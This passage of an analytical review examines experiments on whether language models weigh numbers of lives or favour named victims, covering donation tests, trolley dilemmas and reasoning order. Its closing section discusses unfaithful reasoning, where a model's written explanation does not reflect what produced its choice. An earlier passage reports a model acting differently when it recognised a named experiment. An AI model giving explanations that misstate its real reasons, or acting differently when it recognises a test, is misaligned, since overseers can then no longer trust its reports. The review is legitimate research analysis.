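Another way to look for the norm is to test which details change a model's moral judgments. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

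The researchers put each version to each model 60 times and measured how much the added words changed the chance of breaking the rule:

shift = P(break the rule, with the added words) − P(break the rule, original version)

Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. On average across the models, wording about consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotion and then relationships. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas produced the opposite order.

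| Added to the dilemma | Average shift among people | Rank among people | Rank among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8.3 points | Smallest | Largest |
| Emotional detail | 10.5 points | Middle | Middle |
| A personal relationship | 12.2 points | Largest | Smallest |

The evidence supports saying that these models, on average, rank consequences higher among their reasons than people do. It doesn't establish that they react to consequences more strongly than people, because the human shift of 8.3 points is within the range of most models' shifts, and the people saw only 20 of the dilemmas. Some models broke the pattern, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reacted most to emotion and relationships. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to the rules more, and reacted less to added context, than the companies' older models.

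A stronger reaction to consequences might itself be a fault. The original dilemma already says that killing the leader is the only way to save the hostages, so someone who counts lives has counted theirs before any mention of preventing deaths. Sauter and Schirmer instructed the model that wrote the variations to keep the number of people and the main outcomes fixed, so a consistent counter's answers should barely shift. (The hostage case is a slightly unfair test, because preventing "further crimes" is a benefit that the original leaves out.) A model that changes its answer because a sentence dwells on benefits is responding to emphasis, much as donors respond to a photograph.

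In these dilemmas, reacting to consequences means becoming more willing to kill, lie or break the law. That is closer to instrumental harm than to impartial beneficence. A hospital that wants a model to count patients properly does not necessarily want one that breaks rules whenever someone mentions the greater good.

Even in a plain choice between rescues, a model can give too much weight to numbers. With a scope elasticity of 1.5, it would give 1,000 lives a thousand times the weight of 10, although there are only a hundred times as many people. If every life counts equally, that weight is ten times too high, while a square-root rule, which would give the 1,000 only ten times the weight of the 10, is too low by the same factor. Donation tests in which models gave more to statistical victims than to a named child also call for caution, because a model could prefer statistics without responding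 to how many people they describe.

To distinguish counting lives from a general preference for consequentialist answers, a tester would change only the number in the prompt, as some researchers have done with trolley-type choices. The hostage dilemma is a poor place to start because a model that always refuses to kill would give the same answer for 10 hostages and 1,000, even if it gave great weight to the difference. Asking what a ministry should spend on a rescue that harms nobody avoids this problem. A model that responds only to the mention of saving lives would recommend similar sums for 10 people and for 1,000.

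## The case that everyday narrative responses dominate

A model could know the norm of counting lives and hardly ever apply it. One reason to expect this is that training text probably contains far more stories and appeals about particular victims than criticism of scope neglect. People's requests to a model also usually read more like stories than like tables of costs per life saved. If the model continues each kind of text in its own style, it will answer most requests as a storyteller would and draw on the criticism only when someone asks about scope neglect or writes like an economist.

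### More stories than criticism

Nobody seems to have measured how much training text shows scope neglect and how much criticizes it, but news coverage gives a rough idea. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* describes how photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned while his family was trying to reach Greece, dominated the news around the world in September 2015. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. When 700 refugees drowned in May 2016, newspapers and broadcasters gave them much less attention.

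A model trained on this coverage would see far more documents about one boy's death than about the 700 later deaths. It's less clear what the model would learn about numbers from them, because a report on Kurdi doesn't say that 700 deaths matter less. The model would still have to infer a rule about whom to help from which deaths people wrote about. Charity appeals come closer to supplying that rule, since they follow a child's story with a request for money.

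Ordinary requests share features with these appeals. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find what biases news readers, lists the textual signals of the identifiable victim effect, including a name with an age and family details, first-person testimony, and a focus on one person without wider figures. Someone asking for help with medical bills will naturally write about themselves and their family, and has no reason to mention how many other people the same money could treat. By BAIT's definition, a personal story told alongside wider figures does not trigger the effect, so the worry is greatest when nobody supplies them.

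Researchers who imitate such requests can also leave out the figures. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) has models rate or rank requests for aid, or divide $10,000 among them, by "funding priority". Some versions of the prompt explain priority as who would benefit most, others as who is most deserving. Neither explanation instructs the model to consider how many people a request would help.

Simulations of human behaviour give some support to the claim that models leave knowledge unused. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compared what models know about classic social effects with how well they reproduce those effects when simulating people. The researchers gave one model, GLM-5.3, either neutral background on each experiment or historical material about the original studies. Neither significantly improved its simulations, which scored 0.433 with the background and 0.413 with the historical material, against a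 baseline of 0.453.

This is awkward evidence for the worry, though, because the knowledge that failed to carry over was about how people behave. If a model can describe a human habit without reproducing it, it could also describe scope neglect without showing any.

### Repetition and "metacognitive myopia"

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, propose a psychological explanation for why a model would let a thousand appeals outweigh one good criticism. Metacognition means monitoring and correcting one's own thinking. People with metacognitive myopia use the information in front of them quite accurately but pay little attention to where it came from or whether it is representative. Scholten and colleagues think language models have the same weakness, because every training text changes the model's parameters and nothing in the process discounts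 a text for being unreliable or for repeating another.

They illustrate the effect of repetition with an invented debate about military spending. Three collections of text contain the same arguments for raising spending, while many of the arguments for cutting it appear in only one collection each. The arguments favour cuts if each is counted once, but favour a rise if every repeat is counted too.

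| Position | Different arguments | Appearances in the three collections |
|---|---|---|
| Raise spending (including arguments against cuts) | 8 | 24 |
| Cut spending (including arguments against a rise) | 12 | 20 |

Repetition is common in the text that models learn from. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only 33 per cent of online news articles are identifiably original. They also describe a bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The embeddings associated "he" with prestigious jobs such as doctor three to six times as often as "she", a bigger imbalance than in actual employment. A model that learns from how often people write about single victims could exaggerate concern for them in the same way.

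Suppose again that analysts write 5 per cent of the relevant text and storytellers write 95 per cent, but that other sites copy every story twice and nobody copies the analysts. The odds of an analyst-style continuation then start at 5 to 285. After a prompt with a table of costs, the copying reduces the share of analyst-style continuations from 91 to 78 per cent. As before, the share changes more after a prompt with both the table and a named child, here falling from 51 to 26 per cent.

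But people repeat the criticism too. Many articles about scope neglect use the examples of the birds, Baby Jessica and Rokia, often with the same figures. Developers also commonly remove duplicate pages before training, although this can miss a story retold in new words.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory requires an insensitivity to sources that models don't have. Recognising a fundraising letter helps a model predict the next word, so it can distinguish letters from cost-effectiveness reports however many letters there are. Metacognitive myopia explains why stories might dominate when the prompt is ambiguous, but gives less reason to expect this when someone plainly asks for an analysis. Scholten and colleagues offer it as a theoretical framework and do not apply it to numbers of lives.

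### One question at a time

An early, informal test for scope neglect in a language model concerned company spending rather than victims. In 2023, someone asked GPT-3.5, then a standard model behind ChatGPT, what percentage of revenue a company might reasonably spend to solve a problem that took up one working day a week for each affected employee. The tester varied the share of the workforce affected, asked each question in a separate chat, and told the model to give a gut reaction.

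The model's suggested spending did not rise in proportion to the size of the problem. Once more than 25 per cent of the workforce was affected, it gave exactly the same answer every time. Its answers were also almost identical when the tester made the problem so severe that affected employees could not work at all. The model seems to have matched the question to a familiar kind of staff problem and produced a typical budget for it, largely regardless of how many employees were affected or how badly. Asking it to explain its reasoning first did not remove the scope neglect.

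When the tester put all the questions into one chat, starting with the smallest problem, the model no longer showed scope neglect. The tester suspected that it was trying to keep its answers consistent. This was a quick test of a now very old model, and the tester said it might contain errors. The contrast still matters for the worry about stories, because people usually give a model one request at a time.

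More careful experiments on newer models have since found a similar contrast, though with money instead of lives. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate from −50 to +50 how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They fitted the ratings with the kind of power law that psychologists use for the brightness of lights. An exponent of 1 means that ratings rise in proportion to the amount. When each amount had its own prompt, the exponents for nine post-trained models were between 0.01 and 0.37.

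Marks and Vollberg then gave two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, more to compare.

| What the model could see | Exponent | Effect on the rating of ten times the money |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16–0.20 | About 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| One amount, plus its own earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | About 2.2 to 3.6 times |
| All the amounts together | 0.87–0.98 | About 7.4 to 9.5 times |

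The middle row is closest to the single chat of 2023. Seeing earlier answers helped, but less than seeing every amount at once, and the ratings also varied more from run to run.

Some models rated different sums of money almost the same but still took the amounts into account when choosing. When Marks and Vollberg offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, five of the nine models took the gamble on at least 94 per cent of the trials where it was worth more on average, and on at most 10 per cent of those where it was worth less. A tester who saw only the isolated ratings would have wrongly concluded that these models barely distinguish £1 from £10. A tester could make the same mistake with donations if a model treats "how much would you give?" as a question about how moving the appeal is.

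### Sixteen models and a $5 gift

Raiyan ran the largest test of narrative responses so far, with 51,955 trials in March and early April 2026. The 16 models came from nine developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. In some of the ten experiments, Raiyan taught models about the identifiable victim effect or asked them to reason before answering.

In most of the experiments, Raiyan told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The model read a description of the need, named a sum, rated how upset and sympathetic it felt, and briefly explained its choice. Raiyan ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among likely next words. At 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one, and at 0.7 its choices vary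 more.

The first experiment compares a named child with statistics. One description, adapted from the 2007 donation study, is about Rokia or one of four similar children. The other lists figures, such as three million hungry children in Malawi and 11 million people in Ethiopia who need food. Across all the models, the average donation was $4.06 for the child and $3.79 for the statistical victims. The 27-cent difference is a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.22), though about twice the size of the one found in humans for single victims.

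The average conceals large differences between models. Eight of the 16 gave significantly more to the child, and two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, gave significantly more to the statistical victims. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave more to the statistical victims, but the difference was not significant. Some models favored the child at one temperature and the statistical victims at another.

| Model | Trials | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
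|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 35 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Always $5 for the child, $3 for statistics |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 130 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 130 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 130 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The top and bottom of this ranking are both fragile. Kimi K2.5 has the largest effect but only 35 usable trials. GPT-5.2 has the most negative effect, yet it favoured the child at temperature 0. Claude's lean is a total of $3 less for the children over 65 answers, all of it at temperature 0. Raiyan calls such a model "rationally inverted", but a $3 difference is weak evidence for that.

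The trials may also contain less information than their number suggests. At temperature 0.7, 13 models each answered 50 times about a child and 50 times about statistics, and all 26 averages are exact multiples of 20 cents. Fifty freely varying answers would seldom produce such round averages, but they always would if a model gave the same sum all ten times it saw each of five wordings. If that happened, each average rests on about five independent answers, and the tiny p-values for individual models are misleading.

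The pooled figure also calls for caution. An appendix splits the first experiment by temperature and reports average gifts to the child of $3.62 and $3.52, with effects of 0.24 and 0.10. No weighting of those two averages can produce $4.06. The overall effect looks small and positive, but this discrepancy makes its second decimal place unreliable.

### Rokia beside the millions

If comparison corrects scope neglect, showing a model the child and the statistics together should weaken the child's advantage. Raiyan tested this in 3,903 trials. Models gave $2.94 when they saw only the child and $2.78 when they saw only the statistics, an effect of 0.14. When they saw both, the average donation was $2.85. The effect was 0.07 between seeing only the child and seeing both, and Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation halves the identifiable victim effect.

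How models split money in the joint prompt shows whether they still favor the child over the larger group, which that comparison doesn't measure. They could divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for a food crisis "affecting millions", or keep some. On average they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund, and kept $1.31 (the averages don't add up to exactly $5). Rokia's advantage was 16 cents when models judged the two causes separately and $1.19 when they judged them together, so on this measure comparison made the preference for the child much stronger.

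Comparison helped with money and with the company's staff problem because the model was comparing different amounts of the same thing, so only the amount could affect its answer. It didn't help here, where Rokia and the fund differ in almost every other way too. The prompt also doesn't specify how many people a dollar would help through either, so a model that counted lives would have no clear reason to prefer the fund. This is good evidence that models favour a named child when the prompt doesn't mention results, but it doesn't show what they would do if a dollar fed one child through the first programme and ten through the second.

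### From one victim to three million

Raiyan's most direct test of numbers used 2,492 trials in which 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million children in Mali faced starvation. The average gift fell by 28 per cent, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million, which gives a scope elasticity of about −0.02. The elasticity in the Georgia bird survey was about +0.02.

Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but under the strict definition the total would still rise, only more and more slowly. Here it falls, which is closer to compassion fade. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014), which studied human donors, found that compassion may start to decline with the second endangered life, and that describing several lives as a single unit reversed the decline. The models may have responded in a similar way. When Raiyan added that 100,000 children would fill a large football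 stadium, gifts rose modestly, though they still declined as the numbers grew.

The prompt about one victim gives her a name, Amara, and an age, while the example for 100,000 victims names nobody. Part of the fall in gifts could therefore come from losing the name. That probably can't explain the whole fall, since gifts kept falling roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of victims.

A separate experiment, with 8,275 trials, kept the descriptions more alike. The models read about either one sick child or eight, with details ranging from none to a full portrait of each child. With full portraits, one child received $3.598 on average and eight received $3.594. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect" and concludes that a rich enough story overrides any sensitivity to numbers.

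The other half of the experiment doesn't fit that explanation. Without personal details, models gave $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight, so there was no extra generosity towards the larger group for the stories to override. Adding the portraits raised gifts to the eight by 46 cents and to the single child by 26 cents, which closed the gap. By contrast, people in the original experiments gave more after identification only when there was a single victim.

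### How much follows for numbers of lives

A $5 gift is a poor way to measure whether models weigh numbers of lives. Raiyan suggests that a rational donor's gifts would rise with the number of victims, ideally in a straight line. If a proportional donor gives the full $5 for 3 million victims, they would give 17 cents for 100,000 and less than a thousandth of a cent for a single child. The models could answer only in whole dollars, so such a donor would have given nothing in five of the six conditions.

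A donor who counts lives shouldn't want gifts to rise this way either. Only the number in need changed, so giving the same sum each time would be consistent with counting lives. The decline is harder to defend, because it resembles the students' reluctance to send a plane to a larger refugee camp. It suggests that the same help seems less worthwhile in a larger crisis, but it doesn't show how a model would value helping more people.

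The number of victims also explained only 6 per cent of the variation in gifts. Other factors, including which model was answering, explained most of the rest. The number of victims explained 33 per cent of the variation for Llama 3 70B but essentially none for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B, so a single curve for all language models would misdescribe them.

In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the maximum of $5 every time, whatever they read. They might value the child and the millions very differently, but the $5 limit would hide the difference. When Raiyan excluded these two models, the pooled effect rose slightly to 0.27.

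A bigger problem is that in nine of the ten experiments, including those on joint evaluation and on numbers of victims, Raiyan told every model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". The whistleblowing study found that models' predictions of what people would do differ from what the models choose themselves. A model that gives $2.38 to 3 million victims under Raiyan's instructions may therefore be predicting what a human donor would give. Only the first experiment included prompts without this role, so it is the better guide to how a model responds to a story when it isn't asked to play a person.

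Models may also recognise the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran classic psychology studies on language models, sometimes naming the study in the prompt and sometimes presenting it as a routine task. One study tests whether a participant will go along with several people who confidently give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. GPT-OSS-120B never went along when the task was presented as routine, but it did in 83 per cent of trials when the prompt named the study. In some of those trials, it stated the correct answer before switching to the group's.

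Bose did not test the identifiable victim effect, and recognition doesn't always produce the expected behaviour. The same model never showed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent. But GPT-OSS-120B has the second-largest effect in Raiyan's first experiment, and the description of Rokia is among the best-known texts in this field. Raiyan sometimes replaced her with Moussa or Amina but left the rest of the appeal nearly intact.

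The appeal also specifies that the gift will feed the child and help provide education and basic medical care. The list of figures describes several disasters but not what the money would buy, although the introduction to both versions mentions relief for a food crisis. A model might give the child more because the benefit is clearer. Anyone repeating the experiment could check this by describing the same food and medicine in both versions.

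No one seems to have independently replicated the experiments yet, and Raiyan's page lists the preprint as under review. Developers have replaced many of the tested models, and Raiyan warns that the effect sizes may not hold for their successors. The first experiment still makes it likely that stories influenced the gifts of several leading models in early 2026. The evidence that those models neglect the number of people they could help is much weaker, because none of the four experiments varied that number while holding the cost fixed.

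A better test could reuse the format of *FairFund-Bench*, which gives a model $10,000 to divide. One request would describe a sick child in detail, another would describe a clinic in a few plain words, and both would state how many patients each $1,000 would treat. The tester would raise the clinic's number of patients per $1,000 from 1 to 10 to 100 in separate conversations. If stories dominate, the child's share of the money should barely change.

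## What changes when a model is told of the bias or asked to reason

A model trained on the criticism of scope neglect might need only a reminder to apply it. Psychologists tried this remedy on people two decades ago, and it made them more consistent, but by leading them to give less rather than more.

### The same lesson for people and for models

For *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people sitting alone in a Pennsylvania student centre $5 each to complete a survey about technology. Each person then got a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Half of them first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics about such people. The lesson contrasted the $700,000 sent for Baby Jessica with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who would die in car accidents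 in the coming year.

The lesson halved gifts to the named child and had no significant effect on gifts to statistical victims. Raiyan later gave almost the same text to 16 language models in 3,798 trials.

| | Gift to the named child | Gift to statistical victims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 | $1.66 |
| People, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 | $0.10 |
| Models, no lesson | $2.98 | $2.63 | $0.36 |
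| Models, after the lesson | $2.98 | $2.45 | $0.54 |

(Raiyan gives the gaps for the models. Their average gifts follow from those gaps and an appendix that pools taught and untaught trials, assuming equal numbers of each, so they may be a cent or so out.)

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic argue that there is no correct amount to give, so the bias is only that people treat the two kinds of victim differently. By that standard the lesson worked on people, though only by making them less generous to the child. The researchers' explanation is that people quickly feel sympathy for a described person and deliberate thought can suppress it, while thinking harder about statistics doesn't create sympathy. They also considered whether readers who learned that people give "more" to identifiable victims took this to mean "too much", and gave less to please the researchers. They report that a second experiment,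 which varied this wording, ruled that out.

The models, by contrast, gave the child as much as before the lesson and gave statistical victims 18 cents less, so the gap grew. Raiyan names one exception, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave less to the child but no less to statistical victims.

Raiyan calls this a "bias blind spot", because 94.5 per cent of models could supposedly identify and define the effect. That figure must be a share of answers, since no whole number of models out of 16 comes to 94.5 per cent. The question was also easier than a request for a definition. After the donation, Raiyan asked the model to say yes or no to whether it was aware of the phenomenon "known as the 'identifiable victim effect'", and asked whether this had influenced its answer. Most of these models could probably define the effect, but answering yes doesn't prove it.

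A summary table later in the preprint appears to contradict the main result, listing "bias education" as reducing the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, but the two numbers seem to measure different things. The gap before the lesson was $0.356, and 0.19 is the Cohen's d of the fall in gifts to statistical victims. The appendix supports the main text. It reports an effect of 0.44 at temperature 0 and 0.47 at temperature 0.7 when taught and untaught trials are pooled. If the lesson had cut the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, the pooled effect should have been below 0.35.

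Even so, the widening is less certain than its p-value of 0.004 implies. In three of Raiyan's experiments, trials with the same role, the same basic prompt and no lesson produced gaps of 36, 16 and 17 cents. That 20-cent spread is larger than the 18 cents that Raiyan attributes to the lesson. Another experiment repeated the lesson almost word for word and found a gap of roughly 37 cents, about the same as the gap without the lesson in this experiment. The safer conclusion is that the lesson failed to shrink the gap, rather than that it widened it.

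If the lesson did widen the gap, the cause may be the role the models were given rather than a blind spot. They were again told to answer as a person would, and the lesson then explained that people react weakly to statistics. A model that followed both would lower its estimate of what a person gives to statistical victims, which is the change Raiyan found. Repeating the lesson with no role, or with the model as an adviser, would show whether the role was responsible.

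### Telling a model what it ought to do

In another 5,685 trials, Raiyan compared three introductions to the donation request. Two described how people behave, one saying that they react more strongly to individuals and the other that they react less strongly to statistics. The third called the usual pattern irrational and told the model to be "consistent and rational" and to put resources where they could do the most good.

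The effect was 0.35 with the first introduction, 0.30 with the second and 0.27 with the third. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.66). The instruction to be rational raised gifts to both the child and the many.

The instruction was hard to follow, so this is not clear evidence that models fail to follow the norm even when someone states it. Each prompt described either the child or the statistical victims, so a model trying to be consistent would have had to guess how much it would have given to the other. The model also couldn't choose where the money might do more good, because it could only give to the one appeal or keep the money, and it had no figures on what a dollar would achieve.

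The experiment also had no trials without an introduction, so we can compare one kind of statement with another but can't tell how much any of them changed the models' gifts.

### Thinking step by step about a child

Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, emotional judgment from slow, deliberate judgment. Raiyan expected written reasoning to act like the slow kind and reduce gifts to the child. Instead, in an experiment with 8,238 trials, the ordinary request to think step by step more than doubled the child's advantage.

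| What the prompt asked the model to think about | Named child | Statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the gift's impact, how many people could be helped, the most effective use of the money ("step by step") | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| How the victims feel, their daily life and their suffering ("empathetic") | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
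| Lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness, total welfare ("utilitarian") | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The step-by-step request was far from neutral, so this result doesn't clearly show that models become sentimental when they think. The request mentioned how many people could be helped and the most effective use of the money, yet it produced a larger effect than the request to imagine the victims' suffering.

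The word "impact" may be one reason. Only the child's appeal describes what a gift would provide, which gives a model asked about impact something definite to assess, whereas $5 seems negligible beside the millions in the other description. The utilitarian request was instead about lives saved per dollar, which doesn't fall just because a crisis is large. This is a guess, since Raiyan did not test the phrases separately.

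The utilitarian request closed the gap by raising gifts to statistical victims by 40 cents and gifts to the child by only 15 cents. People in the 2007 experiment became consistent by giving the child less, so on this measure the models responded better.

However, equal gifts don't show that the models were counting lives, since someone who always gave $3 to charity would also give the same amount to both appeals. The request was for the expected number of lives saved per dollar, but neither description included the figures needed to calculate it.

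The averages also combine models with very different results. When asked to think step by step, Llama 3 70B Instruct had an effect of 6.37, which is extremely large for a Cohen's d. It gave the child almost exactly $5 every time, so there was hardly any spread to divide by. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the statistical victims, with an effect of −1.10, and Granite 3.3 8B had an effect of zero.

### The emotional build-up nobody has observed

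Raiyan proposes a mechanism for the step-by-step result. Each token a model writes depends on everything before it, so if the first sentence of its reasoning expresses pity for Rokia, the next is likely to do the same, and the model ends up naming a larger sum. Raiyan calls this "autoregressive emotional scaffolding" and says it still needs to be checked against the reasoning the models wrote.

The instructions have a more basic problem. The prompt asked the model to think before answering, but required an exact format: the donation first, then five ratings, then a brief explanation. If a model followed the format strictly, it named the sum before writing any of its reasoning, so an expression of pity in the explanation could not have influenced the sum.

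Some models may have reasoned before filling in the form. DeepSeek-R1 reasons without being asked, so even the first row of the table includes reasoning for that model. For models that filled in the form without reasoning first, the request can only have worked as a cue. "Lives saved per dollar" is the kind of phrase the analysts in the earlier example use, so it makes an analyst-style answer more likely whether or not the model calculates.

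If the phrase is only a cue, it should close the gap even when the donation comes before the reasoning, but if the reasoning itself closes the gap, it should do so only when it comes first. Anyone with the full responses could test this by separating those with any reasoning before the donation from the rest and comparing the amounts.

Raiyan advises having a model reason about "expected impact per dollar, number of beneficiaries, and cost-effectiveness", and presents this as roughly the same as the utilitarian request. But the wording also resembles the step-by-step request, which had the opposite effect, so an aid organisation should test the exact wording on its own model before relying on it.

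### Arithmetic and kittens

Another experiment tried to change the models' responses by first asking them questions that didn't mention charity. Raiyan reports that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people who did arithmetic first gave less to the child and no more to statistical victims. In 3,701 trials, Raiyan gave models either five arithmetic problems, about things like trains and apples, or five questions about feelings, and then the donation request.

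Models gave the child $3.35 after the questions about feelings and $2.84 after the arithmetic (d = 0.51). They gave statistical victims only slightly more after the questions about feelings than after the arithmetic (d = 0.09). The appendix figures imply that the child received about 50 cents more than statistical victims after the questions about feelings and about 8 cents more after the arithmetic.

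According to Raiyan's summary table, arithmetic reduced the effect by 84 per cent. That figure is relative to the questions about feelings, because every model in this experiment did a warm-up task before donating. Elsewhere in the preprint, models with no warm-up task gave the child between $2.94 and $3.00. Compared with those models, arithmetic seems to have lowered the gift by 10 to 16 cents and the questions about feelings seem to have raised it by 35 to 41 cents, so the questions about feelings apparently had the larger influence.

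The questions called for one-word reactions to a baby, a sunset, home, a newborn kitten and a reunion with a loved one. Several of these suggest caring for someone small or close, so they may have primed the model for an appeal about a child in particular. Questions about awe or boredom would help show whether emotion in general has this effect.

The arithmetic result is not evidence of concern for numbers of lives. The sums led the model to treat the child and the statistical victims more equally, but they included no numbers about people a gift could help, so they gave the model no reason to prefer a larger group.

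### When both options have numbers

Reasoning has helped more when the prompt states how many people each choice would save. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a wide range of models 640 short cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. The groups had one to five people and differed in gender, age, fitness or social status, so a model might have to choose between one doctor and five criminals.

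In half the trials the model reasoned first and then chose. In the other half it chose first and then explained itself. When the groups differed in size, the researchers scored how many of the available extra lives the model saved:

score = extra people saved ÷ extra people it could have saved

A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, one that always saves the smaller group scores 0, and one that chooses at random averages 0.5.

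| | Chose first, then explained | Reasoned first, then chose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons about consequences | About 62% | About 53% |
| Share of reasons about duties | About 38% | About 47% |
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The models saved more people when they reasoned first, in line with the norm of counting lives, whichever trait the case varied. Without reasoning, their average was closer to choosing at random than to always saving the larger group.

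The reasons in the table seem at first to point the other way, because models talked more about consequences in the trials where they saved fewer people. On average, reasoning before a choice was almost evenly split between duties and consequences, leaning slightly towards consequences. The paper's abstract describes this reasoning as tending to favour duties, but it did so only in comparison with the explanations that models wrote afterwards.

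The way Samway and colleagues classified the reasons explains part of this. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort them into 16 types, eight about consequences and eight about duties. The consequence types include saving the greatest number, but also a person's past contributions and physical strength. Treating all lives as equal falls under duties. Models that more often gave equality as a reason before choosing also tended to save the larger group more often. This makes sense, because if each life counts equally, five count for more than one.

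In this study, models that chose before explaining gave explanations that sounded more consequentialist, but their choices saved fewer people. So a tester can't measure how a model weighs numbers by checking whether its explanation sounds consequentialist.

All the models wrote more about consequences when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models. So the numbers affected what the models wrote. But the largest contrast was five against one, so the study doesn't show how much more weight the models would give to 500 people.

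### Reasoning models and groups of models

Developers now train some models to reason at length before every answer. Samway and colleagues compared six of these with the most similar ordinary models, which they asked to reason first. The reasoning models scored higher in all six pairs, averaging 0.95 against 0.82. The gains were largest where the ordinary model scored lowest. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason scored 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary one, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.96 against 0.94 for DeepSeek-V3. However, six pairs is a small sample, and the models in a pair can differ in other ways besides how much they reason.

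*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a second, less useful measure, which is how often 14 models pulled the lever in 27 trolley problems from an online game. The models pulled it in 66 per cent of cases by default and in 82 per cent when prompted to follow utilitarianism. Turning on reasoning raised the rate by 7 percentage points for Qwen and Gemini. The preprint has careless passages, including one that describes a change from 56 to 59 per cent as a decrease.

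Pulling the lever also doesn't always mean counting lives, since the 27 cases include a bribe, sentient robots and the Mona Lisa. In a choice between a cat and five lobsters, the utilitarian instruction lowered the rate at which models saved the lobsters from 41 per cent by default to 29 per cent. The models may have given more weight to the cat's capacity to suffer. A utilitarian might well do that, so telling a model to be utilitarian differs from telling it to save the larger number.

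Two of the cases do vary only the number of lives. Pulling the lever kills one person to save five in the first case, and four to save five in the second. Of the game's players, 73 per cent pulled the lever in the first case and 68 per cent in the second. Every model in the preprint's table of choices pulled it in both. These choices show that the models ranked saving the larger group higher, but not by how much.

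Another way to make models reason more is to have them discuss a problem with each other. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or groups of three for six rounds, then rate how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7. They tested six models and compared these ratings with those each model gave alone.

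In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to save five others, all six models rated the act more acceptable after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. If discussion had made the models weigh lives more heavily, we would expect those ratings to rise too, since flipping the switch saves just as many people.

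On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, willingness to hurt someone for a greater good rose significantly in five of the six models. The results for impartial concern are less clear, because the text reports an overall rise but the table of individual models lists a negative difference for five of the six. The study shows that discussion made models more tolerant of direct harm. It does not show that discussion made them more sensitive to scope, because Keshmirian and colleagues did not systematically vary the number of people saved.

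### Does the written reasoning cause the choice?

A model's reasoning helps predict its choices only if the two are connected. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. A model could choose to save the five because of their number but write about fairness, or it could write a careful calculation that had no influence on its choice.

Samway and colleagues varied whether the model reasoned before or after choosing and kept the cases the same, so their experiment is good evidence that reasoning first changed the choices. It doesn't show why. The cause might be the content of the reasoning or the instruction to think step by step, which could make the model treat the case as an ethics problem instead of making a quick guess.

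The researchers found that the reasons models gave before a choice were more closely related to how often they saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards were. They take this as a sign that reasoning written before a choice is more faithful than reasoning written after it, but acknowledge that they can't establish cause. A model already inclined to save the larger group might mention numbers because of that inclination. They also cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues and by Paul and colleagues, which found that models don't consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write.

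Checking that a model's explanation agrees with its answer doesn't show that the explanation gives the real reason for the choice. When Ding and colleagues ran this check, they found contradictions in 8 per cent of responses by default and 14 per cent when the prompt called for duty-based ethics. In those responses, the explanation can't fully account for the choice. In the others it might, but a model can also give a good justification for a choice it made for other reasons.

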